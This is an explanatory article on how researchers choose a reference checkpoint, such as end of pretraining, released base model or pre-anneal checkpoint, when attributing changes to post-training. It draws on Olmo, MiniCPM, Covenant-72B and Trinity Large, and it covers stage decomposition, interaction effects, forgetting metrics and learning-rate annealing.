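# Choosing a reference checkpoint when measuring what post-training changed

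## How pretraining came to include annealing, instruction data and reasoning traces

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it in stages, each of which starts with the weights (the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network) from the previous stage and changes them by training on more data. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. To find out what the last stages did to a model, researchers compare the finished model with an earlier checkpoint, called the reference checkpoint, and count any differences as the effect of the training in between.

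Choosing a reference checkpoint used to take little thought. Developers trained a base model on a broad collection of text, published it, and then turned it into an assistant with a much smaller round of training, called post-training. If the assistant could do something that the base model could not, researchers credited post-training. Many base models now finish their training on instructions, worked answers and reasoning traces (text that spells out the intermediate steps towards an answer), the kind of material that developers used to introduce in post-training.

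### The stages and what each one optimises

Main pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training lowers the loss

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. The data are mostly web pages, with some code and academic writing. A setting called the learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Late in training developers lower it towards zero. This is annealing, and it changes a model's weights and test scores even when the data stay the same.

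Midtraining uses the same loss as pretraining, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of data. Some developers add a long-context extension, which trains the model on longer documents with the same loss so that it can handle longer inputs.

Post-training usually has three parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with good responses, still by predicting the next token, but the loss normally counts only the response. In preference tuning, the model trains on two responses to the same prompt, and the loss falls as the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating supplied text, a checking program or a second model scores them, and training raises the expected score.

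So the objective changes sharply at preference tuning, but hardly at all between midtraining and SFT. Those two stages differ in their data and in whether the loss counts the prompt, and the second difference may matter very little. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a report on a model whose second pretraining stage included a mix with 70% question-and-answer data, compares leaving the questions out of the loss with counting them. The overall scores were 49.14 and 48.77, respectively. With data of that kind, a late pretraining stage is close to SFT.

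### Olmo 3, a documented case

Most developers publish too little to show how far the stages overlap. The Allen Institute for AI, however, published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (7B and 32B). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that main pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens for the 7B model and 5.5 trillion for the 32B. Midtraining then used a mix of 100 billion tokens for each model, and a long-context extension followed, with 50 billion tokens for the 7B and 100 billion for the 32B.

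Grouping the sources in their list gives this midtraining mix:

| Kind of data | Share of the mix |
|---|---|
| Web pages and academic PDFs | 32.5% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Mathematics, mostly synthetic | 19.2% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Reasoning traces, nine sources | 8.3% |
| Instruction data, two sources | 6.1% |

The instruction data are Tülu 3 SFT (1.1%), which the same institute had assembled for supervised fine-tuning, and Flan (5.0%), which recasts existing benchmark datasets as instructions with answers. Together with the reasoning traces, they come to about 14.4 billion tokens. That is roughly 0.25% of everything the 7B model trained on, but the model saw nearly all of them at the end of training. Counting by label probably understates the amount of post-training-style data, since the synthetic questions and answers (13.9%) are also in a format once expected in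 post-training.

The developers say they included instruction data and traces to "lay groundwork" for post-training. One of the new trace datasets targets abilities such as backtracking and self-evaluation, because earlier research had suggested that base models with these habits do better in reinforcement learning. The team also evaluated candidate mixes after a quick round of SFT, so post-training results helped decide what went into the base model.

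They also tested the combined effect by running midtraining on an intermediate version of the mix, once with the instruction data and traces and once without, at the same total number of tokens. Before any post-training, the model trained with them scored higher in every group of base-model tests. The average rose from 48.8 to 50.7, and mathematics rose most, from 43.1 to 48.7. The size of the gain is not very reliable, because they tested only one intermediate mix and had to reduce the other sources to make room.

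Midtraining can change a model's behaviour as well as its scores. Reasoning models often write "wait" when they go back over a step, and in Olmo 3 the word becomes common before any reinforcement learning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 writes it at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens during main pretraining and 4.03 times after midtraining, at least a hundredfold increase. OLMo 2 7B, the base model of the previous generation, writes it 0.16 times per thousand tokens, and the models that developers built on that base model never write it.

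Before SFT began, the base model for Olmo 3 Think 32B, the reasoning model in the family, had already trained on more reasoning documents than the SFT set contains. The nine sources of traces in the midtraining mix total about 3.3 million documents, including repeats. SFT used about 2.25 million examples, preference tuning 200,000 prompts and reinforcement learning about 105,000. These counts are not directly comparable, because the midtraining documents average about 2,500 tokens, SFT responses could run to 32,000, and SFT went through its examples twice. Some collections appear in both midtraining and post-training. Flan also supplies 19,660 of the prompts for preference tuning, and Tülu 3 SFT supplies some of those for reinforcement learning.

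These additions to pretraining are not obvious from the outside, partly because of how the chat data is formatted. Chat models use special marker tokens to show where a user's turn begins and ends. When Ettinger and colleagues left those markers in the midtraining data, the base model wrote them into its own output, the scoring program could no longer find the answers, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.43% to 0. They then replaced the markers with blank lines between turns, so the resulting base model doesn't look like a chat model even though it has trained on chat data.

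The long-context extension then draws about 66% of its tokens from the midtraining mix again. The developers included this data so that the model would not get worse at short texts.

### Where the practice came from

Olmo 3's developers disclosed an unusual amount, but the practice of mixing instruction data into pretraining was well over a year old by then. *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024), a report from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, describes explicitly splitting pretraining into a long phase at a constant learning rate and a short phase of decay, with SFT data mixed into the second. The report gives two reasons for waiting until the decay phase. The loss falls steeply then, so data introduced at that point should bring the model closer to the kind of text users will give it. A small, good dataset spread over an open-ended run would also have to repeat many times,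 which could do harm.

They took one checkpoint of a 2.4B model from the constant phase and made two copies. One went through the decay phase on ordinary pretraining data, the other on a mix that included high-quality unlabelled text and SFT data. Both then had the same 4 billion tokens of SFT. The first copy scored 40.0 on C-Eval, a Chinese-language knowledge test, and 27.7 on GSM8K, a school mathematics set. The second scored 52.6 and 42.3. To test whether more SFT would have the same effect, they doubled the SFT stage of a 1.2B model from 6 to 12 billion tokens, but C-Eval only moved from 40.9 to 41.2. Introducing the mixed data during decay raised it to 49.1, though the mathematics score fell slightly, from 34.2 to 31.8.

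The better copy received good unlabelled text and SFT data together, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the SFT data. The recipe that Hu and colleagues adopted for the finished model matters more for later comparisons. Its SFT stage used data similar to those of the decay phase, without the ordinary pretraining text. Anyone who treats the end of decay as "before SFT" is therefore comparing a model that has already trained on this kind of material with one that has trained on it for longer.

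Others followed within months. *Zamba* (2024) describes a similar annealing phase and credits MiniCPM with the first detailed public account of the two-phase schedule, though it acknowledges that earlier teams may have used one without publishing it. It also notes that OLMo 1.7, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, was annealed on a mix containing Flan instructions. *Falcon Mamba* (2024) calls instruction data in pretraining "a debated topic" because it may leave a model less flexible for later fine-tuning. Its developers limited the share of instruction data in their decay stage to 3.7%.

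In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) called the second stage of OLMo 2's training "mid-training", a term they took from a 2024 report on the Phi models and from OpenAI. This stage used 5 to 10% of the training computation and lowered the learning rate linearly to zero. Its data pool included 17 billion tokens of Flan but no listed source of long reasoning traces, which were added in the next generation.

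By 2026, reasoning traces were being introduced even earlier in training. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) cites Nemotron 3 Nano, whose developers included SFT-style examples in pretraining. ZAYA1-8B was trained on long reasoning traces in every pretraining and midtraining phase, according to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026). The first phase used 8 trillion tokens, the second used 4 trillion and added instruction-formatted data, and midtraining used 1.2 trillion, most of them from reasoning traces. Every end-of-phase checkpoint of such a model has therefore been trained on reasoning data. Tool-use data is also moving earlier. The midtraining mix in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) contains 39.4 billion tokens of agent traces, which are records of a model working through a task with shell commands, file editors and other tools, in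 some cases over more than 200 turns.

### What counts as midtraining

With so many recipes in circulation, the term "midtraining" is used loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) notes that it "lacks a standard definition" and offers a working one, an intermediate phase between pretraining and post-training that is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. Its data are more specialised than general pretraining data, often code, mathematics or instruction-formatted text, but some general data stay in the mix. If no general data remain, the paper calls the phase continued pretraining.

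This distinction is useful, and Olmo 3's mix counts as midtraining under it because about a third is still web pages and PDFs. Other developers don't always use the term this way. The "mid-training" corpus in *EngGPT2* (2026) consists only of samples in which the assistant's reasoning sits between dedicated tags. Liu and colleagues would presumably class that as continued pretraining, and someone interested in post-training might reasonably call it SFT. MiniCPM's decay stage meets most of the definition but isn't called midtraining. The definition also leaves out the learning rate, although annealing and the new data often begin together. The stages may not stay separate either. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) experiments with mixing midtraining data directly into pretraining or into reinforcement learning.

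Outsiders often cannot tell which recipe a base model was trained with. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) notes that public reports rarely state whether pretraining included instruction data.

### Several checkpoints called "before"

Even with complete information, the phrase "before post-training" no longer picks out one checkpoint. The simplest case is Olmo 3 7B, which offers three candidates:

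| Checkpoint | Tokens so far | Most recent data |
|---|---|---|
| End of main pretraining | 5.9 trillion | Web pages, PDFs, code |
| End of midtraining | 6.0 trillion | The mix with instructions and reasoning traces |
| End of long-context extension (the released base model) | 6.05 trillion | Long documents, plus two-thirds midtraining mix |

The 32B model's developers ran midtraining twice with different random seeds and averaged the resulting weights. They then averaged the last three checkpoints of the long-context extension to make the released base model, so it does not correspond to any single point in training.

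Other families order the stages differently. Ettinger and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 had its long-context extension before midtraining, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 had it afterwards, and GLM 4.5 had it only after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). "The last checkpoint before SFT" therefore means something different in each family. Qwen 3 32B has no released base model.

Suppose two studies report what post-training added to Olmo 3 7B, one starting from the end of main pretraining and the other from the released base model. The released base model was trained on 150 billion more tokens, at least 14 billion of which are instructions and reasoning traces.

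## What a difference between two checkpoints measures

Both studies could be right, because they measure different changes. Let m be any measurement that assigns a number to a checkpoint, such as the percentage of test questions it answers correctly. The change that a study reports is

Δ = m(final model) − m(reference checkpoint),

and it covers everything that altered the weights between those two points. For a model like Olmo 3, write P for the end of main pretraining, B for the released base model and F for the finished model. Then

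m(F) − m(P) = [m(B) − m(P)] + [m(F) − m(B)].

The first bracket is the midtraining part of the change and the second is the post-training part. They add up to the total change because m(B) cancels, no matter what happened during training. A study that uses P as its reference reports the sum, while one that uses B reports only the second bracket, so their results differ by m(B) − m(P).

The split requires the same measurement at all three points. If researchers prompt the finished model differently from the base model, the second bracket also includes the effect of the new prompt. The split works for scores but not for distances. The distance between the weights at P and at F can be less than the sum of the two separate distances, because post-training may undo part of what midtraining did.

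### The split in five Olmo runs

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) scored all three kinds of checkpoint for five Olmo training runs. Its benchmark has 7,000 practical goals from web pages, on subjects from cooking to property law. For each goal, the model receives a list of resources and a required number of steps, and writes the procedure. A second language model then judges whether the procedure has a critical failure, such as a missing step that would stop someone from reaching the goal. The score is the percentage of procedures without one. The second model's verdicts matched the majority view of three human annotators on 80.5% of 200 test cases, so the scores contain some error.

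| Run | End of main pretraining | Released base model | Finished instruct model | Midtraining part | Post-training part | Post-training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.59 | 6.39 | 5.96 | +4.80 | −0.43 | negative |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10.43 | 22.29 | 27.36 | +11.86 | +5.07 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 17.74 | 35.50 | 40.56 | +17.76 | +5.06 | 22% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.59 | 24.91 | 30.23 | +3.32 | +5.32 | 62% |
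| Olmo 3 32B | 31.00 | 38.31 | 43.16 | +7.31 | +4.85 | 40% |

OLMo 2 32B gained 22.82 points after main pretraining, 5.06 of them from post-training, meaning everything after the released base model. Olmo 3 7B gained 8.64 points over the same span, 5.32 of them from post-training. Post-training added about five points in all four of the larger runs, but its share of the total gain varies because the gain from midtraining ranges from 3.32 to 17.76 points.

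The part of the difference that comes from midtraining also doesn't reliably indicate how much post-training-style data the developers used. It was much larger for OLMo 2, whose midtraining pool listed no long reasoning traces, than for Olmo 3, whose mix included nine sources of them.

For OLMo 2 1B, even the sign of the difference depends on the reference. The finished model scored nearly four times as high as the checkpoint at the end of main pretraining, a gain of 4.37 points, but 0.43 points lower than the released base model. That loss is about 30 procedures out of 7,000, or roughly one standard error if the two models' successes were unrelated.

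The fall also disappears elsewhere in the same paper, where Chang and colleagues list a separate set of task scores alongside their counts of formatting errors. There the same three checkpoints get 1.02, 3.47 and 4.34. Formatting errors may be one reason for the fall in the first set of scores. The finished 1B model wrote the wrong number of steps in 37% of its answers, against 10% for the released base model. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 67 tokens against 83, and Chang and colleagues found in larger models that longer answers tend to score better even after controlling for topic and number of steps. So the fall may have more to do with the form of the answers than with their quality.

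The other shares are approximate too. On the second column of scores, post-training's share is higher in every run, for example 31% instead of 22% for OLMo 2 32B and 66% instead of 62% for Olmo 3 7B. The largest difference is for Olmo 3 32B, at 71% instead of 40%. Part of it may come from the reference checkpoint, because the last main-pretraining checkpoint in the table above is from step 579,120, while the second list goes up to step 656,000. The midtraining part for that run therefore probably includes the end of main pretraining.

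Chang and colleagues label the middle checkpoint "midtrain", but they define it as the final base model. For Olmo 3, that checkpoint comes after the long-context extension, so the midtraining part covers both midtraining and the extension. The instruct models also get an extra line of instructions in their prompts, which may account for a little of the post-training part.

### Three questions that need different references

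People who ask what post-training did may be asking different questions. Someone choosing between post-training recipes wants to know what a recipe does to its starting model, so the right reference is the checkpoint where the recipe began. That is usually the released base model, and measured from that starting checkpoint, Olmo 3 7B gains 5.32 points. If the recipe under study is only the reinforcement learning, the reference should be the last checkpoint before it, because a comparison with the released base model would also count the effects of SFT and preference tuning.

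Tracing where assistant-like behaviour comes from means measuring the effect of all the assistant-style data, whichever stage the developer used it in. The reference checkpoint therefore has to come before any of that data. For Olmo 3 7B the natural choice is the end of main pretraining, and the gain from there is 8.64 points. A later reference can miss changes: Olmo 3's habit of writing "wait" dates from midtraining, so a study that starts from the released base model would find the habit already there.

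Some of the 8.64-point gain may come from other data, though, because the model also trained on web pages, academic PDFs, code and long documents between those two checkpoints. ZAYA1-8B's developers used reasoning traces in every phase, so even the earliest end-of-phase checkpoint comes too late to measure the traces' full effect.

Someone deciding whether midtraining is worth its cost wants to know what the finished model would have been like without it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, express this with the notation that statisticians use for the effect of a treatment. Let S be the set of training updates that make up a stage. The effect of the stage is

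τ(S) = m(F) − m(F without S),

where "F without S" is the model that would result from the same training with the updates in S skipped.

If S is the last stage, skipping it leaves the checkpoint from before that stage, so the effect of S is the difference between two checkpoints. Therefore, m(F) − m(B) measures the effect of post-training as a whole on that particular base model. If S is midtraining, the comparison model goes straight from main pretraining into post-training. The studied run never produced that model, so someone has to train it in a control run.

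Zhang, Du and colleagues propose a method that avoids the retraining. It takes the small change that each update in S made to the weights, estimates how later updates carried that change forward, and adds up the results. This takes much less compute than retraining, and they used it to find stages that introduced misleading shortcuts in image classification and toxic text detection. But because the method adds up estimates for single updates, its estimate for two stages together always equals the sum of their separate estimates, so it can't detect an effect that the stages produce only in combination.

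"Without midtraining" can also be defined in more than one way. If the stage is simply skipped, Olmo 3 trains on 100 billion fewer tokens, which alone might make it worse. Ettinger and colleagues kept the number of tokens equal when they tested Olmo 3's instruction data and traces. However, they measured the benefit before post-training, which might have produced the same gain in the model that lacked that data. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar criticism of an earlier study of instruction data in pretraining, which found an advantage after instruction tuning but did not check whether it lasted through reasoning-heavy SFT and reinforcement learning.

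### Why the parts are not separate contributions

Attributing 22% of OLMo 2 32B's gain to post-training and the other 78% to midtraining assumes that post-training would have added the same 5.06 points to a model that had skipped midtraining.

Let D be the model that results from applying post-training directly to P. Midtraining's effect on the finished model is m(F) − m(D), whereas the midtraining part of the split is m(B) − m(P). These are equal only if

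m(F) − m(B) = m(D) − m(P),

that is, if post-training adds the same amount with or without midtraining. If post-training works less well without midtraining, the split understates what midtraining did. If the two stages train the same skills, post-training alone might make up most of the difference, and the split then overstates it.

Chang and colleagues ran a similar test, but varied the amount of pretraining instead of midtraining. They took Olmo 3 7B checkpoints from 10% of the way through pretraining to the end, and gave each the same SFT and then the same reinforcement learning. SFT added 3.39 to 5.36 points, depending on the checkpoint. Reinforcement learning added 3.56 points to the 10% checkpoint and 20.33 points to the last one.

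Over the last 90% of pretraining, the score before any post-training rises from 16.00 to 21.59, about 5.6 points. The gain from reinforcement learning also grows by 16.8 points, so after the same post-training, the fully pretrained model is more than 20 points ahead of the model that stopped at 10%. Comparing the two pretraining checkpoints directly captures only about a quarter of that lead. The interaction between pretraining and reinforcement learning is probably unusually large here, because the reinforcement learning used the benchmark's own judge as its reward and so trained the skill that the benchmark measures.

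The same training data can even help one checkpoint and harm another. One pass of SFT on how-to procedures raised the released Olmo 3 7B base model from 24.91 to 26.13 but lowered the finished instruct model from 30.23 to 22.07. Some of that drop may again reflect shorter answers, which went from 102 tokens to 74 on average. Still, a description of this data's effect on Olmo 3 7B is incomplete unless it specifies the checkpoint.

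Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on synthetic arithmetic word problems, so they could control exactly what each training stage contained. In one experiment, they kept the reinforcement learning fixed and varied the share of pretraining data from a second type of story. All the pretraining examples of that type had only two arithmetic operations.

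When these examples made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning did not carry the model's skills over to the new type of story. When they made up 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations. A before-and-after comparison would attribute this whole gain to reinforcement learning. That is correct in the sense that the gain required reinforcement learning, but it also required enough of these examples in the pretraining data. If both are necessary, their individual effects add up to more than the total gain, and there is no uniquely right way to divide the gain between them.

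In a separate experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that midtraining followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, with the same training budget. These are toy models, so the effect may differ in size in large ones. But it would be surprising if stages that interact this strongly in a simple setting were independent in a more complex one.

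### What an average score hides

Even with the right reference, an average can hide most of what changed. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compare models question by question. They call it forgetting when a question goes from right to wrong, and backward transfer when it goes from wrong to right. If f is the fraction of questions that the model forgets and g is the fraction that it gains, then

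m(after) − m(before) = g − f.

A change of zero could therefore mean that nothing happened, or that the model lost and gained a great many questions in equal numbers.

In practice, a small change in average score can come with many changed answers or with few. Instruction tuning moved the overall score of Llama 3.1 8B from 54.5% to 55.1%, after a correction for guessing, but 10.8% of the questions went from right to wrong and 11.4% went from wrong to right. The score of INTELLECT-2, a 32B model trained with further reinforcement learning, changed similarly little, from 79.0% to 79.2%, but only 1.3% of its answers went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right. The averages alone therefore greatly understate how much training changed Llama.

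Llama's losses and gains also varied by subject. On multiple-choice mathematics it lost 7.3% of the questions and gained 19.3%. On the two tasks that Harmon and colleagues label "culture", one about sports and one about film recommendations, it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%.

Some of this movement is luck, because a model can guess the right option before training and the wrong one afterwards. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If the model scores a, then lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. They estimate the fraction of questions that go from right to wrong by luck as

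(1 − a_before)(1 − a_after)/(k − 1),

and subtract it from f. The same amount comes off g, so the correction shrinks both flows equally.

The correction is probably too small for this purpose. It assumes that a lucky guess before training is independent of a wrong answer afterwards, but a model and its descendant are likely to be ignorant of many of the same questions. Suppose a model taking a four-option test knows the same 40% of the answers before and after training, and guesses the other 60% afresh each time. It scores 55% both times. Guessing alone changes 0.6 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 11.25% of the answers from right to wrong, but the formula subtracts only 0.45 × 0.45 / 3 = 6.75%. The remaining 4.5% would be mistaken for forgetting.

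Harmon and colleagues also use a stricter measure, which counts only questions where two runs of the same model agree both before and after training. It correlates closely with the corrected figures across their tests. This suggests that the method is good at finding where forgetting is worse, though the exact percentages are less reliable.

Harmon and colleagues point out that when an answer goes from right to wrong, the finished model may still have the knowledge but fail to produce it in response to the prompt. Many gains, they add, may likewise come from knowledge that the base model already had.

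The choice of reference affects these counts in a more complicated way than it affects scores, because the gains and losses in the two stages don't add up to those over the whole period. A question that is wrong at P, right at B and wrong again at F counts as one gain in midtraining and one loss in post-training, but as no change between P and F. Finding out which questions each stage affected therefore requires the individual answers at all three checkpoints.

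Harmon and colleagues compared each model with the checkpoint from which its post-training started. That is the right reference for what they were studying, the effect of post-training on existing knowledge. But any question that a model first got right in midtraining, and still got right at the end, appears in their results as knowledge it had all along.

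## Using a checkpoint from before the learning rate was lowered

Moving the reference back to before midtraining solves that problem, because the model has not yet seen the late data mix. Some developers now publish a pre-anneal checkpoint, saved while the learning rate was still high, that researchers can use for this. But annealing improves a model even on data it has been training on all along, so a comparison that starts from a pre-anneal checkpoint also includes that improvement.

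### What lowering the learning rate does

At each training step, the training program uses a batch of text to estimate which way to move the weights to lower the loss, then moves them by an amount that depends on the learning rate. The estimate is partly noise because a batch is a tiny sample of the corpus. Early in training the noise hardly matters, because the weights are far from any good solution and most steps move them roughly the right way. Once the weights reach a region of low loss, the useful part of each step is small, and the noise keeps them moving around near the lowest point without settling on it.

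A model with a single weight w shows how this depends on the learning rate. Suppose the loss is ½hw², so that the lowest point is at w = 0 and h measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. Each step is

w ← w − η(hw + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a random error with variance σ². After many steps, the variance of w levels off at ησ²/[h(2 − ηh)]. The average loss above the minimum is h/2 times that, which for small ηh is about

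ησ²/4.

The extra loss is proportional to the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth removes about nine-tenths of it. But a low rate also slows progress, because each step multiplies the weight's average distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηh, which is close to 1 when η is small. Developers therefore keep the rate high for most of the run and lower it at the end.

This calculation requires no new data. By the time annealing begins, the weight is already centred near the lowest point, and lowering the learning rate just removes the jitter. Real networks have billions of weights and much messier loss surfaces, so the formula is a guide to the direction of the effect but not its size.

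Walsh and colleagues measured the effect of lowering the learning rate on OLMo 2 7B. They took the checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens and lowered the learning rate over another 50 billion tokens of the same data mix. Because the mix didn't change, the run is also a useful control for the effect of the late data. The average score rose from 69.6 to 74.0 on a set of multiple-choice tasks and from 63.2 to 64.5 on tasks with written answers. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, rose from 59.8 to 61.8. (Their text gives the MMLU gain as 20 points, but their table shows 2.) Accuracy on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 28.5% to 27.0%, a difference of three problems. How much a reference checkpoint from before the learning rate was lowered inflates a later gain therefore depends heavily on the test.

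### Four learning rates, one result

It also depends on how high the learning rate was. Walsh and colleagues trained versions of the model with peak rates of 3, 6, 9 and 12 × 10⁻⁴, and abandoned a run at 30 × 10⁻⁴ when training became unstable. The versions with higher rates had lower training loss at first but higher loss later. The 6 × 10⁻⁴ version didn't fall behind the 3 × 10⁻⁴ version until well after 200 billion tokens.

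After 300 billion tokens they took a checkpoint from each version and lowered its rate to zero over 50 billion more. They repeated this over 100 billion tokens for the three higher rates. Later they compared the two lowest rates after 2 trillion tokens, this time annealing on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality data. These are the average scores on nine multiple-choice tasks after annealing:

| Peak learning rate | 300B tokens, then 50B | 300B tokens, then 100B | 2T tokens, then 100B of higher quality |
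|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 62.5 | – | 73.8 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 63.9 | 64.6 | 73.9 |
| 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 64.1 | 64.5 | – |
| 12 × 10⁻⁴ | 63.6 | 64.2 | – |

All four versions ended with almost the same training loss, though it was slightly higher for the lowest rate. A higher rate made annealing more effective, but only by as much as it had made pretraining worse. One possible exception is that, after the 2-trillion-token runs, the version with the higher rate scored 2.8 points better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Walsh and colleagues consider this result interesting but not yet dependable.

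The four runs finish in practically the same place but have different losses just before annealing. This makes a pre-anneal checkpoint an awkward reference, because the improvement measured from it depends partly on a setting that has almost no effect on the finished model. Someone who studies only one run can't see that dependence.

It can also be hard to say when the learning rate was "still high". OLMo 2 7B's rate peaked after 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve that would have reached a tenth of the peak after 5 trillion tokens. The developers cut the curve off at about 4 trillion tokens, when the rate was roughly a fifth of the peak according to the formula. Olmo 3 7B's rate fell the full way to a tenth of its peak. In both runs, the last checkpoint of main pretraining is therefore already partly annealed and should have less jitter than one from a run that holds the rate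 constant until the end.

### Averaging checkpoints, or annealing the reference too

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints can remove some of the jitter without further training. To monitor the 32B model during main pretraining, the Olmo 3 team used averaging instead of annealing, combining four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart.

In the one-weight model, if the four checkpoints are far enough apart for their errors to be independent, their average has a quarter of the variance and so a quarter of the extra loss. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter would give the same reduction. The four checkpoints span 3,000 steps, or about 24 billion tokens at the 32B model's batch size, which is less than half a percent of main pretraining. The model learns little in that time, so the average reasonably represents the model at a single point in the run.

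Errors won't be independent in every direction, because the weights drift slowly where the loss is nearly flat, and 1,000 steps may be too few to remove the correlation with their earlier values. Averaging can also make a model worse. For each of six data mixes, Walsh and colleagues averaged three separately annealed copies of OLMo 2 7B. On multiple-choice tasks, the average beat the best single copy every time, by 0.3 to 2.0 points, but for one mix, accuracy on the 200 mathematics problems fell from 60.5% to 43.0%. Unlike Olmo 3's checkpoints, those copies had already settled before averaging, but the drop is still a good reason to test an averaged reference before relying on it.

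The more direct remedy is to anneal the reference as well. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the researchers trained a modified copy of OLMo 2 1B for 100,000 steps, far fewer than the original. They followed the original's learning rate for 90,000 steps and then lowered it to zero. The original's rate was still high around step 100,000, so a direct comparison would have favoured the modified model. They therefore took the original's checkpoint from step 90,000 and lowered its rate to zero in the same way, on unmodified data. The modified run took 15 days on one machine with eight GPUs, so for a model this small, annealing the reference probably took only about a day and a half on similar hardware.

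### Covenant-72B, where the rate and the data changed together

Most developers don't separate the two effects when they report what annealing did. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a 72B model trained by participants who contributed computing power over ordinary internet connections. Main pretraining used about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text, and the annealing phase used 14.2 billion tokens. They tested the model immediately before and after annealing, with no worked examples in the prompt:

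| Test | Before annealing | After annealing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.1 | +4.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4 | 56.8 | +0.4 |
| WinoGrande | 75.7 | 75.9 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.2 | 80.9 | −0.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.4 | 44.0 | −0.4 |
| PIQA | 82.2 | 81.6 | −0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 80.6 | −0.8 |

The MMLU score rose 4.6 points, while scores on the other six tests fell by a quarter of a point on average. The largest drop was on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday description.

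The MMLU gain can't be attributed to the learning rate or the data alone, because both changed at once. The annealing mix was about 27% instruction data, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code and 13% mathematics, and the rest was ordinary web text. Lidin and colleagues also raised the learning rate again before lowering it. Main pretraining had already lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak, so there was probably less jitter left to remove than in a run at full rate. The data is therefore the more likely cause, but settling the question would require annealing a second copy of the model on web text alone.

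SFT on another 14.8 billion tokens then produced a chat model that scored 67.4 on MMLU. Measured from the pre-anneal checkpoint, post-training seems to have added 4.9 points, but the model had gained 4.6 of them before post-training began. Even the remaining 0.3 may not be a real gain, because the chat model had five worked examples in its prompt and the earlier checkpoints had none.

### Trinity and the "true base model"

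The company Arcee AI has gone furthest in offering a pre-anneal checkpoint as a product for researchers. Its largest model, Trinity Large, has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token. In the announcement, Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the company argues that most base models have "some instruction data baked in". It therefore released an early checkpoint, TrueBase, alongside two later ones from the same run:

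| Checkpoint | Pretraining tokens | Learning rate | Later training included |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueBase | 10 trillion | At its peak | None |
| Base | 17 trillion | Lowered to a twentieth of its peak | Later data phases and long-context extension |
| Preview | 17 trillion | Lowered to zero during SFT | The same, plus SFT and a short stage of reinforcement learning |

The rates in the table come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). Preview is the first of the three checkpoints whose learning rate reached zero, which happened during post-training. Even a comparison of Base with Preview may therefore include a little settling, though by the formula above most of the jitter had gone before post-training began.

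A comparison of TrueBase with Preview includes far more changes. Pretraining continued for another 7 trillion tokens after TrueBase, 70% as many as TrueBase had been trained on. The later phases used less general web text, more code, mathematics and science, and better text within each category. Just before the last phase, the developers also changed how they mixed documents into batches, which cut the step-to-step variation in loss by a factor of 2.4. Long-context extension then added about 117 billion tokens.

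Scores for the two earlier checkpoints appear in Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* and Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, the pages published with the weights. Sirovatka and colleagues report three of the same tests for Preview:

| Test | TrueBase | Base | Preview | Gain before post-training | Gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 78.45 | 82.58 | 87.21 | +4.13 | +4.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.60 | 66.02 | 75.25 | +14.42 | +9.23 |
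| GPQA Diamond | 40.91 | 43.94 | 63.32 | +3.03 | +19.38 |

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 61% of the gain from TrueBase to Preview came before post-training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the share was about 14%, and the 3-point gain from TrueBase to Base is smaller than the standard error of either score. The last column is less certain because TrueBase and Base were prompted with five worked examples, and Sirovatka and colleagues don't state how they prompted Preview.

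Accuracy in mathematics also improved a great deal before post-training. It rose from 48.2% for TrueBase to 65.2% for Base on a set of 500 competition problems, and from 80.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K. Some of this gain must come from the extra mathematical data and some from lowering the learning rate, but we can't tell from the released checkpoints how much each contributed.

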